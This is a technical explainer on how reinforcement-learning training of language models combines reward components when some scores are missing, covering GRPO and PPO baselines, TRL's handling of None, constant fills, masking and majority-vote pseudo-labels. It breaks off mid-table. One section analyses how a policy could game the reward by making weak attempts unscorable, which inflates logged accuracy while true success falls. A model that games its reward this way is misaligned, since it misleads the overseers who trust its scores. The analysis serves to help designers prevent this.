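# Mixing fully scored and partially scored examples in one reinforcement learning run

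## How several scores become one training update

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned higher rewards. Developers of large language models use it late in training, when the model can already write fluent text. The model, called the policy in this setting, writes a response to a prompt. A scorer assigns the response a number, and the training code adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable.

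The two most common types of scorer are verifiers and reward models. A verifier is a program or model that checks a response against a reference answer or a set of tests. Training on its scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A reward model is a neural network trained on human preferences to give any response a numerical score, without a reference answer. Training on its scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

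One response often receives several scores, such as correctness, style and format, and each is called a reward component. A source is a set of training prompts that share the same scorers, such as maths problems or chat requests. A maths problem with a known answer can receive both a correctness score and a style score, so it is a fully scored example. A request for a birthday poem is a partially scored example because it can receive only the style score. The update rule takes a single number for every response from either source, and how the training code computes that number affects how strongly each source shapes the model.

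### The policy gradient

The quantity to maximize is the expected reward: the average reward over all prompts and over the responses the policy would give to them. Its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises that average fastest, has a convenient form:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(R(x,y) - b(x))\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here x is a prompt, y a response the policy sampled for it, R the reward, and π(y|x) the probability the policy with parameters θ assigns to y. The term ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable. The number in front of it sets the size of the step, and its sign determines whether the step makes y more or less probable.

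The subtracted term b is the baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect on this prompt. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a tool in the open-source training library TRL, gives the formula without a baseline, under its traditional name REINFORCE. Both versions produce the same update on average, as long as the baseline does not depend on the response, because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one and pushing them all up by the same amount has no average effect. The baseline reduces noise. If two responses earn 0.9 and 1.0, the version without a baseline pushes both up almost equally, and the preference for the better one emerges only over many samples. A baseline of 0.95 makes the update push the first response down and the second up immediately.

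The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) works out its effect for a simplified policy with a single prompt and a finite list of responses. A response contributes to its own growth in proportion to its current probability times its advantage. A response with a positive but below-average reward therefore pushes its own probability down. The other responses also contribute, in proportion to how similar their features are, so similar responses tend to rise and fall together.

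*DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes a range of training methods in this form, including plain imitation of example answers, where the coefficient on the gradient is always 1. The methods differ in their data, their reward, and how they compute the coefficient. For a given set of responses, a missing score can influence the policy only through the coefficient, so its effect depends on how the separate scores are combined into the advantage.

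### From separate scores to a total

The usual first step is a weighted sum. If response i has scores r(i,1), r(i,2) and so on, and component k has weight w(k), the total is

$$R_i = \sum_k w_k\, r_{i,k}$$

TRL adds the outputs of all reward functions by default and applies weights if the user supplies them. Some recipes do more than add. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a video-reasoning model whose reward for correct responses is multiplied by a factor that falls from 1.0 to 0.95 as the reasoning grows from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). A response with malformed reasoning markers gets a task reward of zero, and the code then overwrites its advantage with −5, bypassing the baseline. The weighted sum is the simplest case, and a missing term is easiest to follow there.

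### Three baselines

*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many of the 2026 training runs below use in some variant. The policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt. The training code scores them all and computes

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards in the group spread around their mean. Every token of response i then receives the same advantage. The original run sampled 64 responses per question; 16 is a common number in the 2026 reports. If all responses in a group earn the same total, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing in that step. (The group mean contains the response's own reward, so it is not quite independent of the response. Without the division, this shrinks the average gradient by the factor (G −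 1)/G and leaves its direction alone.)

Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a model trained for coding and agent work, includes the division in its formula for reasoning tasks but omits it for agent tasks. All the runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) subtract the group mean without dividing. The choice matters a good deal when sources have different numbers of components, as the section on normalization shows.

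A simpler baseline is the mean over all responses to all prompts in the current batch. It works even with one response per prompt, but it compares responses to different prompts. Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of responses to a hard prompt, where every response earns 0.1, and an easy prompt, where every response earns 0.9. The batch mean is 0.5, so every response to the easy prompt gets an advantage of +0.4 and every response to the hard prompt gets −0.4, even though no response did better or worse than the others to the same prompt. Over many samples these shifts largely cancel, for the reason given above, but in any single update they are noise. Mixing sources can make the noise worse, because totals built from two components tend to be higher or lower than totals built from one. Using the group mean as the baseline removes these shifts exactly. TRL also offers a hybrid that subtracts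 the group mean and divides by the batch standard deviation.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO derives, learns its baseline. A second network, the value model, reads the prompt and the response so far and predicts the reward still to come. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), by a team at the developer StepFun, gives the standard estimator for the advantage of token t:

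$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here V(s) is the value model's prediction after the text s, r(t) is the reward at token t, and γ and λ are constants between 0 and 1 that discount later terms. StepFun sets both constants to 1. The predictions in the middle of the sum then cancel in pairs, and if the whole reward arrives at the last token, the sum reduces to R − V(s_t), the final reward minus the prediction made at token t. This has the same form as before, with a learned prediction in place of the group mean.

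*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a controlled study. In some runs, half of the prompts were maths problems with a verifier and half were chat requests with a reward model. Each step sampled only one response for each of 1,024 prompts, so there was no group of responses to the same prompt to compare. A value model can in principle distinguish the sources by the wording of their prompts and predict a different level of reward for each. To the extent that it succeeds, it removes the shift between sources, as a group mean does. However, it has to learn to do this, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that the value model is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one carries a reward.

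Finally, both PPO and GRPO limit the size of the update. For each token, they multiply the advantage by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and they stop rewarding changes once that ratio leaves a narrow band, which is 0.8 to 1.2 in the study by Yin and colleagues. The limit is the same for every source, and it cannot correct an advantage that is too large or has the wrong sign.

### When a component does not exist

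To write down which scores exist, let the availability mask m(i,k) equal 1 if component k exists for example i, and 0 if it does not. The total over the existing components is

$$R_i = \sum_k m_{i,k}\, w_k\, r_{i,k}$$

with the convention that a term with m = 0 contributes nothing. The formula leaves open whether the remaining weights should grow to compensate, and whether some other value should stand in the gap. Software packages answer these questions differently, which is the subject of the next section.

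*Pistis Technical Report* (2026), on a model for text and images, describes what amounts to such a mask. Every task gets a format score, which is 1 if the markers around the reasoning are present and properly paired. Maths, physics, chemistry, chart and text-recognition questions also get a binary score for an exact match with the reference answer. Tasks that involve locating something in an image or a video get a continuous score, the overlap between the predicted and the true region divided by their combined extent. A judge model evaluates answers for long documents, web search and open questions about images.

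If exact match, overlap and judgement count as three separate components, every prompt here lacks two scores. A developer can fill the mask by treating them as three ways of measuring one component, correctness, but then has to calibrate the scores because the three methods use different scales.

A score can be absent because it is inapplicable or because it is unobserved. A correctness score is inapplicable to a poem, which has no correct answer, so any number put in its place is a convention. If a maths problem has lost its answer key, each response is still right or wrong, so the unobserved score has a true value that one can try to estimate. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) deals with this second situation, training on maths problems without ground-truth answers and using the format and length of the response as substitutes for the check. Code tends to blur the difference.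 A reward function in TRL returns None where its reward does not apply, and a programmer would naturally return the same None for a lost answer key.

It also matters whether the score is missing for every response to a prompt or only for some. If no response in a group has a correctness score, their totals are still comparable because they all use the same remaining components. If the grader timed out on one response out of sixteen, that response's total has fewer components than the others, and the group mean averages totals that aren't comparable. Developers of coding agents often have this problem, since they score a response by running it.

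The GLM-5 team records why each attempt failed and excludes those that failed because the test environment crashed. If more than half of the group's attempts remain valid, the code fills the empty slots with copies of valid responses; otherwise it drops the group. In a group of sixteen with nine valid responses, seven slots would hold copies, and the copied responses would count more than once in both the mean and the update. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a different rule for NVIDIA's software-engineering model, under which the code removes from the update all attempts that ran out of turns or in which the agent or the evaluation timed out.

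Removing attempts in which the environment crashed is easier to justify than removing those in which the agent ran out of turns. The GLM-5 team describes crashes as unrelated to the quality of the response, but an agent may run out of turns because it took unproductive steps, and removing that attempt also removes a penalty it may have deserved. The alternative is to give the failure a score, so that none is missing. The model-based verifier that Yin and colleagues used for general questions gives −0.5 when it can find no final answer in the response, which is lower than the score for a wrong answer.

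### Mixed sources in current training runs

Partially scored examples are now common. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, published in October 2026, NVIDIA applies RLVR and RLHF jointly in one stage and routes each sample to the verifier or reward model for its source. The global batch size is 8,192, with 16 responses per prompt. The earlier stage in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) trained on 21 environments and 37 datasets together, including maths, code, safety, chat and long documents, and used a reward model throughout. NVIDIA mixed them because training on all environments at once gave stable gains, whereas training on a single one led to severe regressions on other benchmarks. In the work on *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA found that as the number of environments grew, each domain supplied only a small part of any batch, which diluted its signal and made the domains harder to balance.

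The GLM-5 team likewise trains on mathematics, science, code and tool use in one run, in roughly equal shares, with judges specific to each domain and source that return a binary result. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a run at Tencent that mixes search prompts and general prompts in the same batch but defines the advantage differently for each. Search responses use the GRPO formula. For general responses, each token's advantage is the log-probability that a specialist teacher model assigns to it minus the log-probability that the policy assigned, and no reward is used.

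Some developers avoid mixing differently scored examples. Mellum 2's developers kept only prompts with an unambiguous programmatic check, partly because they were concerned that a reward model's noise could dominate the gradient (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). StepFun trained on verifiable tasks for 600 iterations, then on open-ended ones for 300. According to *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), the developers of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash trained separate specialists and combined them afterwards, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 learned several domains simultaneously. Separation avoids adding up unlike scores within one update, but it requires more runs and, in StepFun's case, choosing an order of training.

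### A running example

A maths problem with a known answer and a chat request are enough to show what the various rules do. The policy writes four responses to each prompt. The two score components, correctness and quality, both have weight 1. Correctness doesn't apply to the chat request, so that score is missing for all four of its responses. The quality scores are the same for both prompts, so any difference in what the policy learns about quality must come from the treatment of correctness.

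| Response | Maths: correctness | Maths: quality | Maths: total | Chat: correctness | Chat: quality | Chat: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | none | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | none | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | none | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | none | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The totals are (1.6, 1.2, 0.6, 0.2) for the maths prompt and (0.6, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for the chat prompt, which has only one score component. Responses 3 and 4 each have the same total on both prompts, but on the maths prompt they scored zero for correctness because their answers were wrong, whereas the chat prompt has no correctness score.

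## Leaving a missing score out or filling it with a constant

The chat request in the running example has no correctness score, but the update rule still needs one total for each of its four responses. The training code can handle this in five simple ways without predicting the missing score: discard the example, drop the correctness term from the sum, fill in zero, fill in the average observed correctness, or drop the term and divide the remaining sum by the total weight of the remaining components. The filled-in value can have no effect on the policy or a large one, depending on the baseline and on whether the score is missing for every response to a prompt or only for some.

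### What the rules do to the total

Discarding partially scored examples is drastic when a component is inapplicable. No chat request has a correctness score, so discarding removes the whole chat source, along with everything the quality score could teach about chat. Discarding a maths problem with a lost answer key removes only one prompt, but it does more harm if the keys are missing in a pattern. A proof is harder to store as a short reference answer than a single number, so a training set without the ungradable problems would contain too few proofs. NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* explains that NeMo RL, the company's training library, supports discarding through a "loss multiplier" attached to each example. A multiplier of 0 removes an invalid example from the loss. The multiplier applies to the whole example, so it can't remove the correctness score and keep the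 quality score.

Dropping the term sounds different from filling it with zero, but in a sum the two are identical:

$$\sum_k m_{i,k}\, w_k\, r_{i,k} = \sum_k w_k\, \tilde r_{i,k}, \qquad \tilde r_{i,k} = \begin{cases} r_{i,k} & \text{if } m_{i,k}=1 \\ 0 & \text{if } m_{i,k}=0 \end{cases}$$

According to Hugging Face, if a reward function returns None for a sample, TRL excludes that function from the sample's reward calculation. The missing score can still influence the result, because leaving a score out of a sum has the same effect as setting it to zero.

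The meaning of a zero fill depends on the scorer. If a verifier gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a zero fill is the score of a wrong answer. In TRL's example of multi-task training, the verifiers give 1 and −1, so zero is the midpoint, which is the expected score of a response with an even chance of being right. The choice of convention hardly matters when every response has a score, because switching only shifts and stretches the scores. When missing scores are filled with zero, switching also changes whether they count as wrong answers or as the midpoint.

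Filling with the average observed score avoids this dependence. The observed correctness scores in the running example are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the fill is 0.5 and the chat totals become (1.1, 0.7, 1.1, 0.7). The average changes as the policy improves, so the code has to keep updating it. A fill fixed at 0.5 from the start will be too low once the policy solves 80% of the maths problems.

The remaining rule divides by the available weight:

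$$R_i = \frac{\sum_k m_{i,k}\, w_k\, r_{i,k}}{\sum_k m_{i,k}\, w_k}$$

The maths totals become (0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the chat totals stay at (0.6, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2), so both sources are on a scale from 0 to 1. Filling the gap with the response's own average over its available components would give the same result. For example, chat response 1, with a quality of 0.6, gets the same total as if its correctness were also 0.6. This is only a convention for a poem, but for a maths problem without its answer key it amounts to guessing that well-written solutions are more often correct.

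Re-dividing also makes quality count twice as much on chat as on maths, because an increase of 0.1 in quality raises a chat total by 0.1 but a maths total by only 0.05. Dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation removes this factor of two when all responses to a prompt lack the same score, but it also changes the weights in other ways, which a later section covers.

### When a constant cancels

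Suppose the code adds the same constant c to the total of every response in a group. The group mean rises by c too, and

$$(R_i + c) - \mathrm{mean}(R_1 + c, \dots, R_G + c) = R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)$$

The constant doesn't change the group's standard deviation either, so the advantages are also the same after dividing by it. For the chat prompt, the advantages before that division are (+0.2, −0.2, +0.2, −0.2) whether the code fills in 0, 0.5 or 100. A developer whose scores are missing for whole prompts can therefore use any constant under GRPO. The earlier worry that a zero marks every poem as a wrong answer doesn't apply here, because all four poems get the same filled-in score and the update depends only on the differences among them.

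A constant of this type appeared in the code of Open-R1, an open reproduction of the DeepSeek-R1 training recipe. Lynnzake (2025), in *Fail to parse gold solution*, quoted a correctness scorer that gives every response a score of 1 if it can't parse the reference answer, with a comment explaining that this skips the example. It does so when the group mean is subtracted from each score, because all responses to a prompt share the same reference and therefore all get a 1. But the constant still inflates the logged accuracy. If the policy solves 40% of the problems and 5% of the references are unreadable, the logged accuracy is 43%. Hugging Face's *Reward Functions* describes a correctness scorer in TRL that returns None when it can't parse the reference.

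TRL's hybrid of group mean and batch standard deviation is an exception, because the constant still affects the size of the step even though it cancels when responses are compared. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, the library's code as of April 2026, computes the standard deviation from the totals before subtracting any mean, so it includes the gap between sources. In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.51 with a zero fill and 0.43 with a fill of 0.5, which makes all advantages, on maths as well as chat, 17% larger with the higher fill. A fill of 10 would raise the standard deviation to 5.1 and shrink every advantage to about a twelfth of its size with the 0.5 fill.

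### Batch means and value models

Against a batch mean, the constant does not cancel. This baseline is common in simple implementations: the sample code for REINFORCE in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* uses the average reward in the batch. With a zero fill, the running example has a batch mean of 0.65, and the advantages are

| Response | Maths, zero fill | Chat, zero fill | Maths, fill of 0.5 | Chat, fill of 0.5 |
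|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.95 | −0.05 | +0.70 | +0.20 |
| 2 | +0.55 | −0.45 | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| 3 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| 4 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.70 | −0.20 |
| Average | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

With the zero fill, all four chat responses, even the best, get a negative advantage, so the update makes them less likely. Filling with 0.5 raises the chat average from 0.4 to 0.9, equal to the maths average, which removes the offset. Dividing by the available weight nearly removes it, giving averages of 0.45 and 0.40 and offsets of ±0.025.

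How large the offset is depends on the mix. Let q be the share of chat responses in the batch, μ the average correctness on maths, c the fill and w the weight of correctness. If both sources have the same average quality, the average advantages are

$$\bar A_{\text{chat}} = -(1-q)\,w\,(\mu - c), \qquad \bar A_{\text{maths}} = +q\,w\,(\mu - c)$$

The less common source gets the larger offset. If chat made up a tenth of the batch, a zero fill would give chat an average offset of −0.45 and maths +0.05. Both offsets vanish at c = μ, which is the reason for filling with the average observed score. With a zero fill, they grow as the policy gets better at maths, because μ rises.

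Like any shift that depends only on the prompt, the offset cancels on average but adds noise. The mean square of the four chat advantages, a rough guide to how much a single update fluctuates, is 0.04 with the fill of 0.5 and 0.10 with the zero fill. With the zero fill, more than half of the fluctuation on chat would come from the missing correctness score, which contains no information about chat. In PPO and GRPO, the offset also no longer cancels exactly once the policy differs from the version that generated the responses, because the limit on the probability ratio works differently for positive and negative advantages.

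A learned value model removes the constant from the advantages only after learning to predict it. Suppose the code starts adding 0.5 to every chat total, and the value model corrects a tenth of its remaining error at each step. The chat advantages are too high by 0.5 at first, by 0.17 after ten steps, and by a little less than 0.05 after 22 steps. If the fill follows the average observed score, it keeps changing, and the value model always lags slightly behind it. This lag matters most for runs like those of Yin and colleagues, which had no group mean to subtract.

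### Scores missing for single responses

Now suppose the grader times out on one response to the maths prompt. The correctness scores are (1, 1, 0, missing). Whatever the code fills in for response 4 goes to that response alone, so it no longer cancels. With a fill of c, the group mean is (2 + c)/4, and the correctness part of response 4's advantage is

$$c - \frac{2 + c}{4} = \frac{3c - 2}{4}$$

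This is negative when c is below 2/3, the average of the three observed scores, and positive when c is above 2/3. When c is exactly 2/3, it is zero, so the missing score pushes response 4 neither up nor down.

| Treatment of response 4 | Group mean | Responses 1 and 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill with 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Fill with 0.5 | 0.63 | +0.38 | −0.63 | −0.13 |
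| Fill with the observed average, 0.67 | 0.67 | +0.33 | −0.67 | 0 |
| Fill with 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

The fill also changes the advantages of the three scored responses because it shifts the mean they share. A zero fill gives the correct responses higher advantages, and the wrong one a less negative advantage, than the observed scores alone would. The last row shows the effect of reusing Open-R1's constant of 1 for faults that affect single responses. The constant was harmless when the reference was unreadable, but here it rewards the response that was not graded.

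Removing response 4 from the group gives the other three the same correctness advantages as the neutral fill, but it also discards response 4's quality score. That score is 0.2, below the group's average of 0.4, so the neutral fill gives response 4 a total advantage of −0.2. With a zero fill, its total advantage is −0.7, mostly because the grader timed out.

If the grader returns a score for only one of the four responses, a neutral fill provides no correctness signal, because that score is its own average and the correctness part of every advantage is zero. A zero fill would still produce an update if that one response was correct, with +0.75 for it and −0.25 for each of the others. But that update would treat the three ungraded responses as less correct than the graded one. The GLM-5 team's rule of dropping a group unless more than half of its attempts are valid avoids relying on such comparisons.

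### How TRL handles None

In TRL, the result depends heavily on the step at which a missing score becomes a number. The library calls each reward function on all responses and stores the results in a table with one row per response and one column per function. A function may return None for any response. The code converts None to NaN ("not a number"), a value that represents undefined results. An ordinary sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN, so the code has to use operations that skip NaNs. The user chooses between two settings for combining the columns.

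The default, "sum_then_normalize", multiplies each score by its weight and adds up each row, skipping NaN, which is equivalent to filling missing scores with zero. The code then takes an ordinary mean and standard deviation over all the totals in the group. If correctness is the only component and its scores are (1, 1, 0, None), the totals are (1, 1, 0, 0), and the advantages after dividing by the standard deviation are (+0.87, +0.87, −0.87, −0.87). With a verifier that scores 0 and 1, the ungraded response is treated exactly like a wrong answer. With scores of 1 and −1, as in the library's multi-task example, its total would fall between those of a right and a wrong answer.

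The other setting, "normalize_then_sum", handles each column separately. Within each group it computes the mean and standard deviation of the observed scores, skipping NaN, and subtracts and divides. The missing score is still NaN at this point. Only then does the code add up the columns, again skipping NaN. The gap becomes a zero here too, but after the subtraction a zero stands for an average score. In the example, the observed mean is 2/3, the three scored responses have differences of +1/3, +1/3 and −2/3 before division, and the missing score contributes nothing. A last step subtracts the mean of the whole batch, which is already zero, so the gap stays neutral. (The setting also changes how strongly each component counts, which the section on normalization covers.)

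For the chat prompt, where all four responses lack a correctness score, the gap is harmless under both settings. Under the default, subtracting the group mean removes the zero, and under the other setting, the correctness column never enters the sum. The documentation's description of None as a way to train on several tasks at once is therefore sound if each function returns None for whole prompts, but misleading if a function returns None for only some of the responses to a prompt.

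"Normalize_then_sum" follows NVIDIA's Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), but NVIDIA's own code handles missing scores differently. That code, a modified version of TRL shown in *DLER GDPO*, replaces every NaN with 0 before it normalizes the columns. For (1, 1, 0, None), it computes a mean of 0.5 instead of 2/3, and the ungraded response again counts as wrong. The published formula averages over all G responses and contains no mask, so neither implementation contradicts it. Someone who moves a training run from one implementation to the other could change the penalty for a timeout without changing any setting.

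TRL has changed how it handles a response for which every reward function returns None. In April 2026, its code gave such a response a total of zero, included it in the group mean, and logged a warning. The current rule, which Hugging Face's *OpenReward Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* described in October 2026, excludes the response from the baseline and gives it an advantage of zero. With correctness as the only component, the scores (1, 1, 0, None) now give a baseline of 2/3, the same as a neutral fill. But the documentation limits the exclusion to responses that no function scored. If response 4 has a quality score, it stays in the comparison and can get a nonzero advantage, and the default sum would still count its missing correctness score as zero. Adding a style score to a run could therefore cause missing correctness scores to penalize responses again.

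The warning is worth reading because it can reveal a labelling mistake. TRL's multi-task example labels its programming prompts "code", but the reward function for programming checks for the label "coding". Both reward functions therefore return None for these prompts, every response in the group gets the same total, and all the advantages are zero. Anyone who copies the example will train only on the maths problems. The change of rule makes no difference here, since a group contributes nothing to training whether it is excluded or its totals are all equal.

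### Unscorable answers and wrong answers

The policy partly controls whether a response can be graded. It can write its final answer in a form the parser can't read, keep reasoning until it runs out of tokens, or submit a program that crashes the test environment. How the code handles a missing score therefore affects which behaviours training makes more common.

Suppose a verifier gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the code assigns the value u to an unscorable response. If an attempt would succeed with probability p, its expected reward is p if the policy finishes it properly and u if the policy makes the response unscorable. Making the response unscorable therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever u is greater than p. This never happens with a zero fill, because p can't be negative. A neutral fill sets u to the average observed score for the prompt, so the policy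 gains by making the response unscorable whenever p is below that average.

Suppose that half of the attempts at a problem begin well and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half begin badly and succeed 10% of the time. If the policy finishes every attempt, the average score is 0.5. On an attempt that has begun badly, finishing has an expected advantage of −0.4, while an unscorable response has an advantage of 0. Training therefore pushes the policy to make such attempts unscorable. If it always did this, accuracy among scored responses would rise from 50% to 90%, but the share of all attempts that solve the problem would fall from 50% to 45%.

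When the observed average rises, so does the fill, which can lead the policy to abandon more attempts. Suppose the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5. Once the policy abandons every attempt below 0.5, the average of the rest is 0.75, and the attempts between 0.5 and 0.75 are now below average. Abandoning those raises the average to 0.875, and the cycle continues. This is the worst case, since it assumes that the policy can estimate its chances accurately and make a response unscorable at will. A real policy would do both imperfectly, but the incentive is present as soon as it can do either to some degree.

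Software for training agents can create this incentive by default. OpenReward connects TRL to external environments, in which an agent works on a task through tools. According to Hugging Face, OpenReward's default reward function returns the last score that any tool reported during the episode, or None if no tool reported one. In the Eigent/SETA environment, only the tool for submitting a solution returns a score, so an agent that never submits gets None. Suppose one of four agents succeeds, two submit wrong solutions that score 0, and one never submits. The baseline is 1/3, so the wrong submissions get −1/3 before division, and the agent that never submitted gets 0.

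A zero fill avoids this problem but makes the policy pay for the grader's faults. If the grader fails at random on a fraction f of responses, this does little harm: every response's expected score shrinks by the factor 1 − f, and the better response remains the better one. The trouble starts when failures depend on the response. Suppose a grader times out on 5% of short programs and 20% of long ones, and that short programs are correct 60% of the time and long ones 70%. With a zero fill, the expected scores are

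$$0.95 \times 0.60 = 0.57 \ \text{(short)}, \qquad 0.80 \times 0.70 = 0.56 \ \text{(long)}$$

and training favours the short programs although they are more often wrong. With a neutral fill of 0.65, the expected scores are 0.60 for short programs and 0.69 for long ones. The order is right again, and the gap of 0.09 is close to the true gap of 0.10.

Neither constant is right for every gap, because the right value depends on what caused the gap. Hugging Face's advice for OpenReward is that the environment or a custom reward function should return an explicit failure score if giving up or reaching the tool-call limit should count as failure, while infrastructure or grader faults can stay unscored. The GLM-5 team's record of why each attempt failed makes the same distinction possible. The verifier that Yin and colleagues used goes further and scores a response with no final answer below one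 with a wrong answer, so even a hopeless attempt is worth finishing in a readable form.

The cause of a missing score is not always clear, because a program that uses up its test environment's memory can produce the same missing score as an environment that broke down by itself. Running the grader again helps to separate the two, since a fault in the response, unlike a random one, will usually recur. Hugging Face also advises monitoring the share of responses that get a score, alongside the mean reward. This is necessary with TRL because the mean it logs for each reward function covers only the responses that function scored, so the policy in the example above would appear to have improved from 50% to 90%.

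### Masking truncated responses

The most common borderline case is a response cut off at the maximum length. A verifier can score it, normally as zero because it has no final answer. But the reasoning up to that point may have been sound, in which case the zero reflects the length limit more than the quality of the work. Some developers therefore mask such responses, which means excluding the tokens from the loss.

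Hugging Face's TRL and NVIDIA's NeMo RL can both mask truncated responses, but neither does so by default. Hugging Face describes masking as good practice for stable training because it avoids wrongly penalizing these responses, and cites *DAPO*, a 2025 paper on large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, for this view. NVIDIA gives a similar reason and recommends masking for tasks where truncation is expected, such as long-form reasoning and mathematical proofs.

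In both libraries, masking removes the response from the loss but keeps its score in the baseline. Suppose three finished responses have correctness scores of 1, 1 and 0, and a fourth is truncated and scores 0. The group mean is 0.5, so the finished responses get +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, and the truncated one gets no update. If the baseline also excluded the truncated response, the finished ones would get +0.33, +0.33 and −0.67.

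This detail changes what the policy learns about length. Leaving a response out of the loss has the same effect on the policy gradient as giving it an advantage of zero, or a reward equal to the baseline. Let φ be the share of responses that finish and a the accuracy among those. With truncated responses counted as zeros, the baseline is φa, and the average advantage of a finished response is

$$a - \varphi a = a\,(1 - \varphi)$$

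The average advantage of a finished response is positive as long as some responses are truncated and some finished ones are correct. With half of the responses truncated and an accuracy of 0.6 among the rest, it is +0.3, so the policy still learns to finish. If the baseline covered only finished responses, their average advantage would be zero. Keeping the truncated scores in the baseline therefore preserves part of the incentive to finish that masking otherwise removes.

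With a mask, a wrong answer in this example gets −0.3 and a truncated response gets 0, so on a problem the policy can't solve, running on until the limit is still better than committing to a wrong answer, as with the neutral fill. Whether that matters depends on what the truncated responses contain. In a passage that NVIDIA quotes to explain a different part of the method, *DAPO* observes that overly long samples often contain "gibberish and repetitive words", and argues that a loss which fails to penalize them leads to an unhealthy growth in length. A mask removes the penalty from the samples that reach the limit. It is therefore easier to justify when the truncated responses are mostly sound arguments that needed more room than when they are mostly loops, and a developer can find out which by reading a few dozen of them.

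Masked and unscored responses can also affect the size of the update. TRL's default loss sums the contributions of all tokens and divides by the number of tokens in the batch. The April 2026 code counts those tokens before it applies the mask, so masked tokens still count toward the divisor. Truncated responses are the longest, so their share of the count can be large. If a tenth of the responses reach the length limit and each is five times as long as the others, they make up 36% of the tokens, and the update is 36% smaller than it would be without them. NVIDIA's loss formula avoids this by counting only unmasked tokens.

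The same dilution applies to responses that no function scored. Hugging Face notes that their advantage is zero but their tokens still count in the divisor. If the grader fails on a large part of a batch, the scored responses therefore contribute less to that step's update. The unscored responses also remain subject to the KL penalty if it is switched on, which pulls the policy back toward a reference model, usually the one it started from.

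## Filling a missing score with a prediction

Filling a missing score with a constant gives right and wrong answers the same score, so at best it keeps the missing score from doing harm. When a correctness score is unobserved, as when a maths problem has lost its answer key, the alternative is to predict one for each response, so that the policy can still learn something about correctness from that problem.

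Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantages are linear in the scores, so the update would be right on average if each response's score were its true chance of being correct, given everything in the prompt and the response. Real predictors are less accurate than this. Their errors can distort the update more than a badly chosen constant would, because they vary between responses and subtracting the group mean does not remove them.

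### Pseudo-labels and the hybrid reward

The most common predictor is a majority vote. The policy writes several responses to the problem, the code extracts their final answers, and the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) explains that the majority answer tends to be right more often than a single response, and that the vote is a useful training signal as long as this remains true.

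Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, combined such votes with true answers in one run, which they call semi-supervised RLVR. The hybrid reward is

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} \mathbb{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y) = a(x)] & \text{if the true answer } a(x) \text{ is known} \\ \mathbb{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y) = \tilde a(x)] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here ans(y) is the final answer in response y, ã(x) is the majority answer, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The code recomputes the majority answer each time the policy answers the problem, so the pseudo-label can change during training.

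The policy's own confidence can replace the vote in the second line. One measure, self-certainty, is the average distance between the policy's next-token probabilities and a uniform distribution over all tokens. Another is entropy, which is low when the policy concentrates its probability on a few continuations. Both give every response a score without comparing answers. Using either measure assumes that confident responses are more often correct.

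A learned scorer is a third option. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) trains a verifier on a small set of labelled problems and applies it to responses to unlabelled ones. It keeps the responses that the verifier classifies as correct with low uncertainty, then trains the policy on them with supervised fine-tuning. The same verifier could also supply scores for reinforcement learning.

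### How a wrong majority reverses the update

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a problem whose true answer is 42. Three responses give 42, four give 41, and one gives 7, so the majority answer, 41, is wrong. The table shows the advantages, before division by the standard deviation, with true scores and with majority-vote scores. In the last column, each response's score is the share of the group that gives the same answer.

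| Final answer | Responses | Advantage, true scores | Advantage, majority vote | Advantage, vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (correct) | 3 | +0.63 | −0.50 | −0.03 |
| 41 | 4 | −0.38 | +0.50 | +0.09 |
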